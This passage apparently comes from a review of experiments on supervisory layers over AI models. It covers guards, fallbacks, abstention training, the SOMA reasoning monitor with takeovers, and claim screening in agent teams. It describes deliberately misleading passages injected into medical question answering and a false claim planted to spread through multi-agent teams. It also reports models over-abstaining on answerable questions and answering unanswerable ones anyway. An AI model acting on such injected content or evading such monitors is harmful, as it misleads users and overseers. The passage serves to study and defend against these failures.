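| Worst condition | −0.83 | −0.41 | −1.39 | −0.36 |
| Conditions worse than the reference | 7 | 7 | 9 | 4 |

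On OCT-C8, the guard was clearly worth having. It turned a 1.39-point loss under severe blur into a 1.00-point gain and kept 17.34 of the 19.88 points gained under severe contrast loss. On Kermany-4, it halved the worst loss but gave up two thirds of the average gain, and it left the number of conditions below the reference unchanged. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much more a designer cares about the worst condition than about the average.

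A guard of this kind can't block harms without also blocking some repairs, because both occur when the alternative differs from the reference, and the guard can't always tell them apart. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found the same with language models' answers to mathematics problems. Its guard kept some correct answers from being replaced but also rejected some correct replacements.

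The evidence for the retinal guard is weaker than it looks in the table. Han and De Wilde designed the guard after seeing where the gate had failed, and they trained it on validation images with the same 15 kinds of damage used in the test. The results therefore show only how the guard performs on kinds of damage it was trained on. For a shift that nobody has validated, they advise keeping the reference.

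### Review thresholds on damaged images

Human review is supposed to catch what the guard misses. Han and De Wilde set the review threshold on undamaged validation images, aiming for at most 2% errors among the answers the system accepts. The threshold met this target on undamaged test images, where the system accepted 913 Kermany-4 images with one error and 2,584 OCT-C8 images with 35 errors (1.4%). With damaged images, it met the target in 12 of 15 conditions on Kermany-4 but in only two of 15 on OCT-C8. Review may therefore fail as a supervisory layer's last safeguard in the same conditions that make the models unreliable.

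The product's confidence would not be a good substitute. The product made about 100 errors on undamaged OCT-C8 images, 37 of them with at least 95% confidence. A plain average of the two models made only five errors with confidence that high. Multiplying probabilities treats agreement as independent evidence, so on a yes-or-no question, two models with 90% confidence in the same answer produce a combined confidence of 98.8%, even if they share the same mistake.

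Han and De Wilde produced all the damage in this experiment by altering finished images, and did not test scans from other machines or hospitals. Because 31.7% of the OCT-C8 images are exact copies of images in Kermany-4, the second dataset is only partly an independent check. At least 724 OCT-C8 test images also came from patients who appear in that dataset's development images. Removing either group of images left the main pattern intact, but the drop in the number of losing conditions did not consistently hold. On a third dataset, OCTDL, the gate scored 91.28% and the product 91.62%.

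### Medical questions with misleading evidence

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) tested a similar safeguard on a language model that answers medical exam questions. The model's direct answer is the reference decision. The system may also have a retrieved passage or a chain of reasoning, either of which may be deliberately misleading. When a model used the misleading passages uncritically, its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%.

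The system, Med-TrustRouter, obtains five answers to each question and releases one of them. It can keep the direct answer, answer from the passage, review the supplied reasoning, ask a second model to verify the direct answer, or reconcile the passage with what the model already knows. For each of these actions, 30 small regressions, each fitted to a different resample of the training cases, estimate the probability that the answer is right. Their average is μ, and their standard deviation σ shows how much they disagree. The system then calculates:

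score = (μ of the action − μ of the direct answer) − 0.25 × σ of the action

If the highest-scoring action is not the direct answer, it must pass a safety test with three conditions. Its score must exceed the direct answer's by at least 0.02, its σ must be no more than 0.30, and its score must be at least −0.05. If it fails any condition, the system releases the direct answer.

Suppose the direct answer has a μ of 0.60 and a σ of 0.08, and the answer from the passage has a μ of 0.72 and a σ of 0.16. Their scores are −0.02 and 0.08, so the answer from the passage scores higher, and it also passes the test. If its σ were 0.32, its score of 0.04 would still be higher than the direct answer's, but the system would keep the direct answer because the estimate would be too uncertain.

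The test is more permissive than it sounds because the formula also penalises the direct answer for uncertainty. A direct answer with a μ of 0.70 and a σ of 0.20 scores −0.05. An alternative with a μ of 0.69 and a σ of 0.04 scores −0.02 and passes all three conditions, although the system estimates that it is slightly less likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest average accuracy on development data, provided that the router kept the correct direct answer in at least 70% of the misleading cases where it could have overturned one. The router could therefore overturn up to 30% of those correct answers, which is a loose limit for a safeguard meant to do no harm.

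They tested the system in seven settings: four with misleading passages or reasoning, and three ordinary exams.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Always answer from the passage | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| Most common of the five answers | 75.8% | 59.8% |
| Gated Verify, a fixed verification rule | 76.1% | 61.9% |
| InstructRAG, a method for using retrieved passages | 78.0% | 54.6% |
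| Med-TrustRouter | 78.9% | 69.2% |
| Perfect choice among the five answers | 90.9% | 81.3% |

The router's lead over InstructRAG on average accuracy is within statistical noise, but its lead in the worst setting is large. It had the highest accuracy in only one of the seven settings, where it tied with the verifier, but it did not do very badly in any of them. It needs an average of 5.8 model calls per question and costs about eight times as much as the direct answer.

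The estimates have to match the model that gives the answers. With a much smaller language model, a hand-written router using the same signals fell to 35.1% in its worst setting, while a refitted Med-TrustRouter reached 52.9%.

### Keeping a wrong default

A layer that favours the default can also fail by keeping a wrong answer it could have corrected. This matters most on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, where the direct answer was right 48.1% of the time and the answer based on the passage was right 69.7% of the time. A strict safety test would block many useful overrides there.

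Zhang and colleagues therefore added a *trusted-evidence gate*. When a separate judge model marks the passage as trustworthy, the router skips the safety test and can't keep the direct answer. It has to either answer from the passage or review the supplied reasoning. With this gate, the router scored 70.5% on PubMedQA.

In the run for which Zhang and colleagues give full results, the router scored an average of 3.8 points higher than the direct answer, and PubMedQA accounts for 3.2 of those points. The average gain therefore reflects the router's use of good evidence more than its resistance to bad evidence.

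Removing the gate hardly changed average accuracy (from 78.77% to 78.74%), but the lowest accuracy in any setting fell from 68.2% to 63.90%. The latter figure matches 154 correct answers on PubMedQA's 241 test questions and no whole number of correct answers in any other setting. PubMedQA therefore apparently lost 6.6 points, and because the average barely moved, the other six settings must have gained about 1.1 points each on average. The gate seems to have raised accuracy on PubMedQA while lowering average accuracy across the other settings.

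The routing figures fit this explanation. The gate handled 15.6% of the 2,377 test questions, or about 371, and at least 130 of those 371 came from outside PubMedQA. The judge recognised 92.2% of the poisoned evidence in the development data. If it approves a misleading passage, the router must abandon the direct answer even when that answer is right. An exception for trusted evidence therefore needs its own bound, such as a second check on the judge or a cap on how often the exception applies.

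### What the safeguards contribute

Zhang and colleagues write that keeping the direct answer by default prevents regression, their term for harm, "by construction". Their own counts contradict this:

| Misleading material | Questions | Repairs | Harms | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 927 | 48 | 32 | +1.7 points |
| Reasoning | 556 | 31 | 28 | +0.5 points |
| Passages, harder questions | 85 | 4 | 8 | −4.7 points |
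| Reasoning, harder questions | 97 | 10 | 7 | +3.1 points |
| Total | 1,665 | 93 | 75 | +1.1 points |

The router overturned 75 of the 1,422 correct direct answers (5.3%), with rates from 4.0% to 12.9% across the four settings. The design guarantees only that the router will reject actions that fail the safety test, and the trusted-evidence gate can skip that test. An action that passes can still be wrong because the test relies on estimates. Under this kind of attack, the router kept harms fairly rare and made slightly more repairs than harms.

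On the harder questions with misleading passages, the router damaged twice as many answers as it repaired. With only 85 questions, this could be chance. The router scored 68.2%, its worst result in that run, while keeping the direct answer every time would have scored 72.9%. According to the break-even rule in *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a method that repairs a share *f* of wrong answers and damages a share *d* of right ones helps only when the original error rate exceeds *d*/(*f* + *d*). Here *f* was 17.4% and *d* was 12.9%, so the router would have helped only if the direct answer had been wrong on more than about 43% of the questions, and it was wrong on 27%.

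Ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, show which parts the router depends on. Accuracy in the worst setting fell from 68.2% to 56.0% without the judge's assessments, to 58.8% without the signals about agreement between the five answers, and to 63.9% without the reconciling action.

Zhang and colleagues report no ablation that removes the default to the direct answer. The router used that default on 31.4% of questions, but they do not report how often it prevented a harm and how often it prevented a repair, so its contribution is unknown. Measuring it would be simple because all five answers are already available. Researchers could release the top-scoring answer every time, without the safety test, and count the repairs and harms again.

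The misleading material is also artificial, since a language model wrote it. A medically trained reviewer checked 196 examples and found 13 that supported the right answer. The results cover exam questions rather than patients.

### When the reference is simply better

Selective fallback can look successful just because the model it supervises is poor. Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, studied models that predict how a cell responds when researchers alter two genes together. The reference is very simple: it adds up the measured effects of altering each gene alone. Gao let a layer replace a model's riskiest predictions with this sum and tried four risk signals, including how far the prediction was from the sum. The table gives the mean absolute error, so lower is better, and uses whichever signal worked best:

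| Dataset and model | Model alone | Selective fallback | Always the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman, GEARS | 0.0336 | 0.0144 | 0.0142 |
| Norman, CPA | 0.0175 | 0.0142 | 0.0142 |
| Norman, Ridge | 0.0118 | 0.0121 | 0.0142 |
| Joung–Zhang, GEARS | 0.0512 | 0.0200 | 0.0190 |
| Joung–Zhang, CPA | 0.0192 | 0.0186 | 0.0190 |
| Joung–Zhang, Ridge | 0.0187 | 0.0185 | 0.0190 |

Fallback cut the error of GEARS, a specialised neural network, by 57% on the Norman data. But GEARS did not beat the sum in any of the 119 evaluations across the two datasets. Every prediction the layer left to GEARS therefore made the result worse, and the right policy was to stop using GEARS for this task.

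On the Norman data, by contrast, ridge, a simple linear model, beat the sum in 60 of 75 evaluations, and fallback slightly increased its error. Fallback beat both the model and the sum only on Joung–Zhang, for models that were better than the sum on some gene pairs and worse on others. Even these small gains are somewhat overstated, because the table reports the best signal, chosen after the results were known.

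How well a warning sign works also depends on how error is measured. Distance from the sum was an excellent warning sign for GEARS when Gao measured error over all genes, but a weak one for the 20 genes that responded most. A supervisory layer tuned to overall error could therefore miss failures on the genes that a biologist cares about.

Deng and Wang (2026), in *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target*, found that a comparison can also mislead when the models have had different training. On 18 prediction tasks, they compared models that combine two data sources with models that use only one. One combining method improved the score by 6.0% over a single-source model that had missed a training stage, but by only 0.1% over a single-source model with the same training. Most of the apparent benefit of the second source had come from the extra training.

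Always combining the sources was clearly worse than the better single source on 5 to 10 of the 18 tasks, depending on the method. Deng and Wang then made the single source the default for each task, and the system combined sources only when that looked better on held-out data. This improved the average score by 2.2% to 6.3%.

The choice was sometimes worse than the single source, even when the average gain was positive. With one way of calibrating the predictions, this happened in 4.4% to 6.1% of runs. With another, it happened in 19% to 23% of runs for three of the four methods. In one *BridgeRouter* test, four training runs had a "rescue precision" of 76% to 94%. A fifth, which differed only in its random seed, switched models much more often and had a rescue precision of 42%. A cap on the share of cases the layer may override would have limited the switching in that run, even if nobody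 had noticed the run was faulty.

### A scope that is too narrow

Designers often allow an override only where the default has no evidence of its own. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of limit on an agent with long-term memory. Stored facts, such as a user's address, can go out of date without warning. For each question, the agent either uses the stored fact or answers without it, and learns only later whether it chose well.

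The default is a local rule, which uses a fact only if the latest known result for that fact shows that using it helped. The alternative is a global rule, which pools the 32 latest results across all facts. In the full system, a governor lets the global rule override the local one only if the global rule would have done better over the last eight known results.

The narrower limit lets the global rule act only when the local rule has no clear evidence, either because there is no result yet or because using the fact made no difference. On 30 test sequences, this was about as accurate as the full system, at 72.4% against 71.6% and 72.3% for the latter's two versions. In those sequences, 81% of the disagreements between the rules arose because local evidence was missing or tied.

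The limited version failed when groups of facts went out of date together. On questions where the two rules disagreed, it was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the full system. The affected facts had already produced good results, so the local rule had evidence, but it was obsolete. A limit based only on whether evidence exists can't handle this case.

The governor's exact design mattered less than its permission to override. A simpler method that always follows whichever rule has recently done better also reached 94.2%. The stricter governor led to slightly fewer harmful uses of outdated facts, with 707 against the simpler method's 746 across the 30 sequences, which contain 33,792 questions.

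The cautious version of the full system did worse when feedback came late. In tests with 16 facts, it beat the better of the two rules by 5.8 points on disagreements if results arrived after one question, but trailed that rule by 24.4 points if they took 96 questions. With the longer delay, many facts had no clear result, and the local rule kept answering without one. A version that also consults the global rule in those cases stayed 6.2 points ahead. The agent therefore needed both permissions, one for when evidence is missing and one for when recent results contradict the evidence.

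Requiring more agreement before an override, another common limit, doesn't reliably make overrides better either. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) raised the number of supporting answers needed to overturn a majority vote from five to eight. Overrides became rarer, but the share that repaired an error did not consistently rise. The unanimous overrides involved only five different questions, too few to tell whether unanimity itself helps or hurts. A stricter condition does limit the number of harmful overrides, because it permits fewer overrides overall.

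### Weights that point the wrong way

Down-weighting is a milder way to change a default, and Wang and colleagues measured what happens when the weights are wrong. HetMedAgent, their system for heart patients, writes each specialist's weight into the prompt of the language model that drafts the decision. They compared the computed weights with no weights at all and with the two specialists' weights swapped. Everything else stayed the same. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one:

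| Task | Computed weights | No weights | Swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of admission | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| Cause of admission | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.766 |
| Severity | 0.727 | 0.704 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.798 | 0.777 | 0.758 |

On average, the computed weights gained 0.021 over no weights, and the swapped weights lost 0.019. A supervisory layer that often down-weights the wrong specialist could therefore cancel the benefit of weighting. The loss from swapping the weights was larger for the risk of admission, at 0.064.

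Severity was an exception, where swapped weights did better than no weights and almost as well as the computed ones. Perhaps the language model benefited from seeing any weights at all, or perhaps the two specialists were about equally useful for that task. Either way, the model did not always use the weights as the designers intended.

This makes a limit on weights hard to interpret in such a system. In a linear average, a specialist's weight caps how far it can move the combined probability, but a weight in a prompt is only text, and no formula limits how strongly the language model responds to it. For example, if the specialists' confidence scores were 0.8 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.57 and 0.43, and swapping them would change each by just 0.14. Even a tight cap on weight changes might allow a large change in the decision. Designers can find out whether it does only by altering the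 weights, as Wang and colleagues did, and counting how many decisions change.

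## Experiments on rejecting outputs and abstaining

When a supervisory layer replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the harm shows up in the results as an error, but withholding a right answer does not. A system can look safe because it answers very little. The results of experiments on rejecting or abstaining therefore have to include how many cases the system still answers.

### Unsafe acceptance without coverage

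Saif Malik, working alone and without funding, built MAVS-GC, in which a supervisory layer can reject, constrain or escalate the outputs of several specialists. Malik reports test results in a funding request on the funding site Manifund. When the data was deliberately and heavily corrupted, MAVS-GC had an accuracy of 85.30%, compared with 43.24% for ensembles, and an "unsafe acceptance" rate of 0.45%, compared with 67.61%. When specialists failed, its accuracy was 89.95% and its unsafe acceptance rate was 1.35%. The main claim concerns severe corruption, which a June 2026 summary by AInauten News puts at level 0.6 and above. On clean data, MAVS-GC was competitive but not generally more accurate.

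Malik doesn't define unsafe acceptance. The ensembles are right in 43.24% of cases, so their unsafe acceptance rate of 67.61% can't be the share of all cases in which they release a wrong answer, which is what the name suggests. That share could be at most 56.76%. The rate may instead be the share of wrong outputs that the layer accepts, or it may count some right answers as unsafe because the data behind them were corrupted.

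Under either definition, a system that rejects everything scores zero. Discarding 99.3% of the ensembles' outputs at random would also reduce the score from 67.61% to 0.45%. Suppose specialists produce 850 right and 150 wrong outputs. One layer accepts 830 right and 5 wrong outputs, and another accepts 100 right and 5 wrong. Both accept the same number of wrong outputs, but the second rejects 750 right ones, and 4.8% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, compared with 0.6% for the first.

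One likely way the project could fail, according to Malik, is that the layer cuts unsafe acceptances "only by over-rejecting too aggressively". Neither Manifund nor AInauten News gives the rejection rate, which would show whether this happens. Malik mentions public code repositories for the benchmarks, but searches do not find them. If the accuracy figure counts a rejected case as a failure, MAVS-GC must have answered at least 85.30% of cases under high corruption. If the figure covers only accepted outputs, or the predictions before rejection, MAVS-GC could have answered far fewer. The 0.45% is therefore not yet evidence that the layer can distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

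### The price of fewer errors

*Honesty over Accuracy* reports errors and coverage together. Its training method, *reinforced hesitation*, gives a model one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. By the logic of Chow's rule, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the penalty divided by one plus the penalty. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10.

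Merely stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect on older models. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never abstained on 1,273 medical exam questions, even when the prompt set the penalty at 100. The researchers therefore trained a separate copy of a small model under each penalty. These are the results on 2,538 hard competition problems in mathematics:

| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
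|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The mildest penalty removed 5.2 wrong answers per hundred problems and only 0.9 right ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers but also 19 right ones, which is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does five times as much. The penalty is also an imprecise control. Raising it from 1 to 2 removed about nine right answers for every wrong one, so the model trained at 1 was the better choice even when an error counted double.

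A low error rate can be misleading when a model rarely answers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, a model trained at a penalty of 5 gave wrong answers to only 0.94% of the questions, compared with 49.9% for the unpenalised model, but it answered only 7.25% of the questions. At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.6%. The researchers note that this is consistent with the penalty, because no medical model in the study reached 91% accuracy even on the questions it answered.

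### Which problems the models skip

Abstaining is useful if the system would have got the problem wrong. In logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, most abstentions were on such problems. Models trained at penalties from 1 to 5 skipped 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, the model skipped every puzzle.

On the mathematics problems, abstentions became less well targeted as the penalty rose. The unpenalised model solved only a third of the problems skipped at a penalty of 1, but it solved 54.8% of the 321 skipped at a penalty of 5 and 75.2% of the 878 skipped at 10. If the larger set contains the smaller, the 557 extra problems were only slightly harder than the rest, since the unpenalised model solved about 87% of them, compared with 93% of all the problems outside the smaller set.

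Abstention was less well targeted on the medical questions. The model trained at a penalty of 1 skipped nearly half of MedMCQA, and the unpenalised model got 37.6% of the skipped questions right, against 50.1% overall. A threshold that works for one specialist may therefore discard far more correct answers from another.

### Passing skipped problems to a less cautious model

The researchers also tested a cascade. The model trained at a penalty of 10 tries each problem first. If it abstains, the problem goes to the model trained at 5, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0. The last column below, worked out from the published rates, gives the accuracy on the problems that each added model answered:

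| Last model in the cascade | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on newly answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | |
| Penalty 5 | 82.6% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 88% |
| Penalty 2 | 86.7% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 83% |
| Penalty 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 75% |
| Penalty 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 32% |

The final handover brought back twice as many errors as right answers. The cascade should stop one model earlier and leave the remaining 4.6% of problems to a person, unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than half the benefit of a right one. Limiting the cascade's depth is a way to bound the errors that a fallback reintroduces.

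The cautious models at the front of the cascade contributed less than it appears from the table. The model trained at a penalty of 5 gets 81.8% right and 5.2% wrong on its own, almost the same as the first two models together. The full cascade beats the unpenalised model alone by only 1.5 points. A majority vote over 16 answers from the unpenalised model reaches 91.1%, though it takes ten times as many model calls.

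Asking the same model again also turns abstentions into answers. For the model trained with a penalty of 1, allowing up to 64 attempts on the logic puzzles raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, reduced abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%, and raised wrong or unusable answers from 3% to 7%. Software that automatically retries after "I don't know" can therefore undo much of an abstention policy, so the number of retries needs a limit too.

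### Decision models that miss the fallback

In the cascade, ordinary code passed a problem to the next model whenever a model abstained. Some systems leave that choice to a *typed decision model*, which picks one option from a fixed list and returns a probability. *Lost in the Fallback* tests whether such models pick the fallback option when the rules call for it.

Each test question belongs to a known category, and the model sees fifteen regular options and a fallback called "Other". For example, "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" belongs to the category "distance". In one version of the test, "distance" is among the regular options and is the right choice. In another version, "mountain" replaces it, so the right choice is "Other". The researchers define "Other" in two equivalent ways, by listing the categories it covers or by stating that it covers every category without its own option.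 A reliable model should answer correctly under all four combinations of version and definition.

Four models took the test on three datasets. These are the results on TREC50, a set of 500 general questions:

| Model | Picks the right regular option | Picks the fallback when listed | Picks the fallback when defined by exclusion | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 84–88% | 88.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
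| SemIf | 82–83% | 72.8% | 60.4% | 45.6% |
| JevK5 | 83–85% | 57.8% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Intern | 80–84% | 59.4% | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Across the three datasets, the models got all four combinations right on 18.2% to 81.0% of questions. They chose the fallback in 1.4% to 25.7% of the cases where a regular option was right.

Failure to understand the question explains only part of this. In a separate test, Intern classified 329 of the TREC50 questions correctly. On those questions, with the fallback defined by exclusion, it was right 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option and 23.1% when the category belonged to the fallback. When given the correct category, JevK5 always picked the right regular option but still missed 28.9% of the required fallbacks under the listed definition and 85.2% under the exclusion definition. Small changes in presentation also mattered. In one set of questions,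 renaming the fallback from "Other" to "None" reduced how often SemIf chose it when required from 53.1% to 29.7%.

Another test is closer to what a supervisory layer does. The models received estimates of how good a fast answer and a slower, better one would be, along with the extra cost of the slow one. They had to choose "Defer" when the slow answer was worth the extra cost. Each question appeared in two requests that differed only in the weight given to the cost, so that "Fast" was right in one and "Defer" in the other. No model got both right on any of the 128 questions. Two always chose "Fast", which would look like a low false-alarm rate in a test where deferring was never right. When the requests included the computed value of each choice, two models got every pair right.

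This suggests having the model classify the question and ordinary code apply the fallback rule. For Intern on TREC50, with the fallback defined by exclusion, this division raised the share of questions handled correctly in both versions from 21.0% to 65.8%. The remaining errors come from misclassified questions, which also triggered the fallback in 22.8% of the cases that didn't need it.

Adjusting the threshold for choosing the fallback has limited benefit because it can also increase unnecessary use. For Intern, a tuned threshold raised correct use of the fallback from 22.6% to 75.6%, but raised unnecessary use from 1.4% to 20.6%. If missing a needed fallback is as bad as using an unnecessary one, the tuned threshold is better only when more than about 27% of cases need the fallback. The researchers also set thresholds to keep unnecessary use below 5%. Nine of the twelve combinations of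 model and dataset stayed within this limit, but some of these models still handled very few questions correctly in all four versions. When the thresholds came from a different dataset, 19 of 48 comparisons exceeded the limit, by as much as 12.4 points.

### A reminder before a takeover

A layer that watches a model while it works can collect evidence over time and start with something milder than a handover. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, tested this form of graded escalation. Jev, a fast decision model, reads the reasoning of a larger model about every 256 tokens (word fragments) and estimates the probability *p* that it shows a described behavior. One such behavior is noticing that a problem lacks necessary information but still trying to produce a definite answer. The controller then updates a score:

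new score = max(0, old score + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

A probability above 0.5 raises the score and one below 0.5 lowers it. When the score first becomes positive, the system inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets the score to zero. If the score later reaches a threshold, the system takes over by ending the reasoning and making the model either refuse or give its final answer. If the score falls back to zero first, the episode ends without a takeover.

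For example, one problem asked for the value of a fraction but left out the last term of the sum in the denominator. Jev's first estimate was 0.63, which triggered the reminder. The next three were 0.85, 0.88 and 0.94, which raised the score to 1.7, 3.7 and 6.5. The last score passed the threshold of 4, so the system took over, and the model correctly refused after 1,392 tokens. Without supervision, the same model had noticed the gap but answered anyway, after 6,148 tokens.

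Qian and colleagues tested two reasoning models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions:

| | Qwen3-8B alone | With SOMA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | With SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstains | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable: right | 88.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| Answerable: abstains | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Tokens written | 3,837 | 32% fewer | 4,238 | 48% fewer |

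The even split makes these results look better than they would in most uses. With Qwen3-8B, SOMA gains 16.7 correct abstentions per hundred unanswerable questions and loses 3.8 right answers per hundred answerable ones. If a correct abstention and a right answer count equally, SOMA helps only when more than about 19% of questions are unanswerable. In 1,000 questions of which 50 are unanswerable, it would gain about 8 correct abstentions and lose about 36 right answers. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the threshold is about 7%.

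A rival method, which uses a trained probe to read the model's internal state, did at least as well as SOMA. On Qwen3-8B it reached nearly the same abstention rate (86.5%) with fewer false abstentions (5.0%), and on the other model it did better on both measures. SOMA's advantage is that it needs no training or access to the model's internals.

Qian and colleagues also used SOMA to stop models that keep rechecking an answer they have already reached. It cut output tokens by 36% and 16%, and average accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.4 points. A takeover in this use usually keeps the answer the model already has, so it does less damage than a refusal.

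The reminder contributed little to the gains on unanswerable questions. On a subset of the tests, reminders without takeovers raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate only from 72% to 74% and lowered the other model's from 36% to 32%. Takeovers without reminders did almost as well as the full system. The reminder was more useful when models were rechecking answers. SOMA saved 42% of Qwen3-8B's tokens with the reminder and 22% without it, although accuracy was 1.6 points lower with the reminder. The experiment is therefore little evidence that a mild first step makes the stronger one safer.

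### How a takeover goes wrong

Qian and colleagues tested takeover thresholds on 200 practice questions and chose, for each model, the lowest of those that turned the fewest right responses into wrong ones. On the unanswerable-question task, the chosen threshold produced 18 repairs and 3 harms for Qwen3-8B, and 31 repairs and 1 harm for the other model. This procedure minimizes harm only among the thresholds tried, which did not include never taking over, so even the best threshold could do more harm than a designer would accept.

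Two failures show the threshold's limits. In one, a model made an arithmetic slip and then began to check its result. Jev correctly detected the repeated checking, but the takeover made the wrong answer final. Without the takeover, the model would have found the mistake and solved the problem correctly. In the other, a model had solved a problem about factors of a polynomial but kept raising the possibility that some answer options were missing. After the reminder, Jev's estimates stayed between 0.66 and 0.72, which is only mild suspicion, but five of them were enough to reach the threshold and force a refusal.

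The false refusal points to a weakness in the scoring rule, which adds the scores as if each reading were separate evidence. Successive readings cover much of the same text, so if the monitor scores one passage slightly too high, the rule can count the same mistake several times. Capping how much each reading adds wouldn't fix this, because each contribution was already small. A designer could instead count only evidence from text written since the last reading.

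The savings also leave out the monitor's tokens, because Qian and colleagues count only those written by the reasoning model. On an average Qwen3-8B question, SOMA saves about 1,200 tokens, while Jev makes up to ten calls and reads roughly 10,000 tokens. Reading a token costs less than writing one, but whether the system saves money or time depends on prices and delays that the experiment didn't cover.

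### From one model to several specialists

*Honesty over Accuracy*, *Lost in the Fallback* and SOMA measure how well one model abstains, chooses a fallback or responds to a monitor. A layer over several specialists can use those measurements to set a first threshold for each specialist. It can't simply add the measurements up, because the effect on the final answer depends on how the specialists' errors and the monitors' false alarms coincide. Qian and colleagues did not test several monitors at once, and MAVS-GC has several specialists but lacks the coverage figures needed to use its results.

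The rule for combining alarms could matter more than the quality of any one monitor. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a system of safeguards for groups of AI agents, can allow an action, send feedback to the agent, ask the user for confirmation, or block the action. When its safeguards produce different responses, it applies the most restrictive one. Suppose five specialists each have a monitor that wrongly calls for abstention in 8% of good cases, as SOMA does with Qwen3-8B. If any one monitor can stop a case, the system withholds 34% of good answers when the false alarms are independent, but only 8% when they always coincide.

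Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce the 34% to about 5%, but the system would miss any failure that only one monitor can detect. Specialists that handle different kinds of input are likely to have many such failures. To choose between the two rules, a designer has to run all the monitors on the same cases and record which alarms coincide, how many wrong answers each rule stops, and how many correct answers it withholds.

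## Experiments on agent teams, robots and industrial plants

An intervention in a team of agents, a robot or a chemical plant changes the starting point for every later step, whereas one in a system that answers separate questions affects only one answer at a time. A discarded message can leave the next agent with nothing to work on, and a robot can avoid breaking safety rules by never moving, but then it doesn't do its job. Researchers testing these systems therefore have to report completed tasks as well as prevented violations, just as they have to report coverage as well as errors when testing classifiers.

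### How a false claim spreads through a team

Language-model agents often work as a team of specialists, such as an architect, a programmer and a reviewer, that read one another's messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams built with six popular frameworks and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. The claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, reached every agent in five frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop it.

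In LangGraph, a framework in which one coordinator passes work to the other agents, a claim planted with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one planted with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of them.

The claim spreads faster when more agents repeat it. If each agent that holds the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β per round, a reader with *m* such colleagues adopts it in that round with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*m*. With β = 0.37, the value fitted to a team in which every agent reads every other, that probability is 37% with one such colleague and 75% with three, even if all three got the claim from the same source.

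Xie and colleagues derive from this model that the claim starts to spread when βρ > δ. Here δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, and ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, measures how densely the agents are connected. The condition fails for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero and the formula therefore predicts no growth. In a test, a codeword still reached 92% of the agents in a chain because each one passed it to the next.

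### Screening claims while keeping the team intact

The supervisory layer in this study can't remove an agent or change who reads whom. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones:

- If a claim follows from the record, the layer lets it through.
- If a claim contradicts the record, the layer holds the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.
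- If the record doesn't settle the matter, the layer's response depends on its mode. The light mode forwards the claim with a warning label. The balanced mode checks it if it comes from an influential agent such as a coordinator, and the strict mode always checks it.

A cap on rewrites prevents endless loops. If a sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the layer eventually drops that claim and delivers the rest. This is a narrow form of rejection, because the team keeps the agent and its other work.

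Besides the share of results free of the planted claim, the study reports *safe completion*, the share of tasks that end with a result that is both free of the claim and usable. These are averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the claim:

| Defence | Results free of the claim | Safe completion | Tokens per safely completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
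| Guardrail on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Limits on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim screening, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim screening, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim screening, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The whole-message guardrail scores fairly well in the first column, but it replaces a suspicious message with a placeholder, so the next agent also loses everything correct in that message. The guardrail's token use looks low only because the figures leave out failed tasks. If failed tasks use about as many tokens as successful ones, the guardrail uses about 180,000 tokens per safe completion, compared with about 24,000 for the light claim screening.

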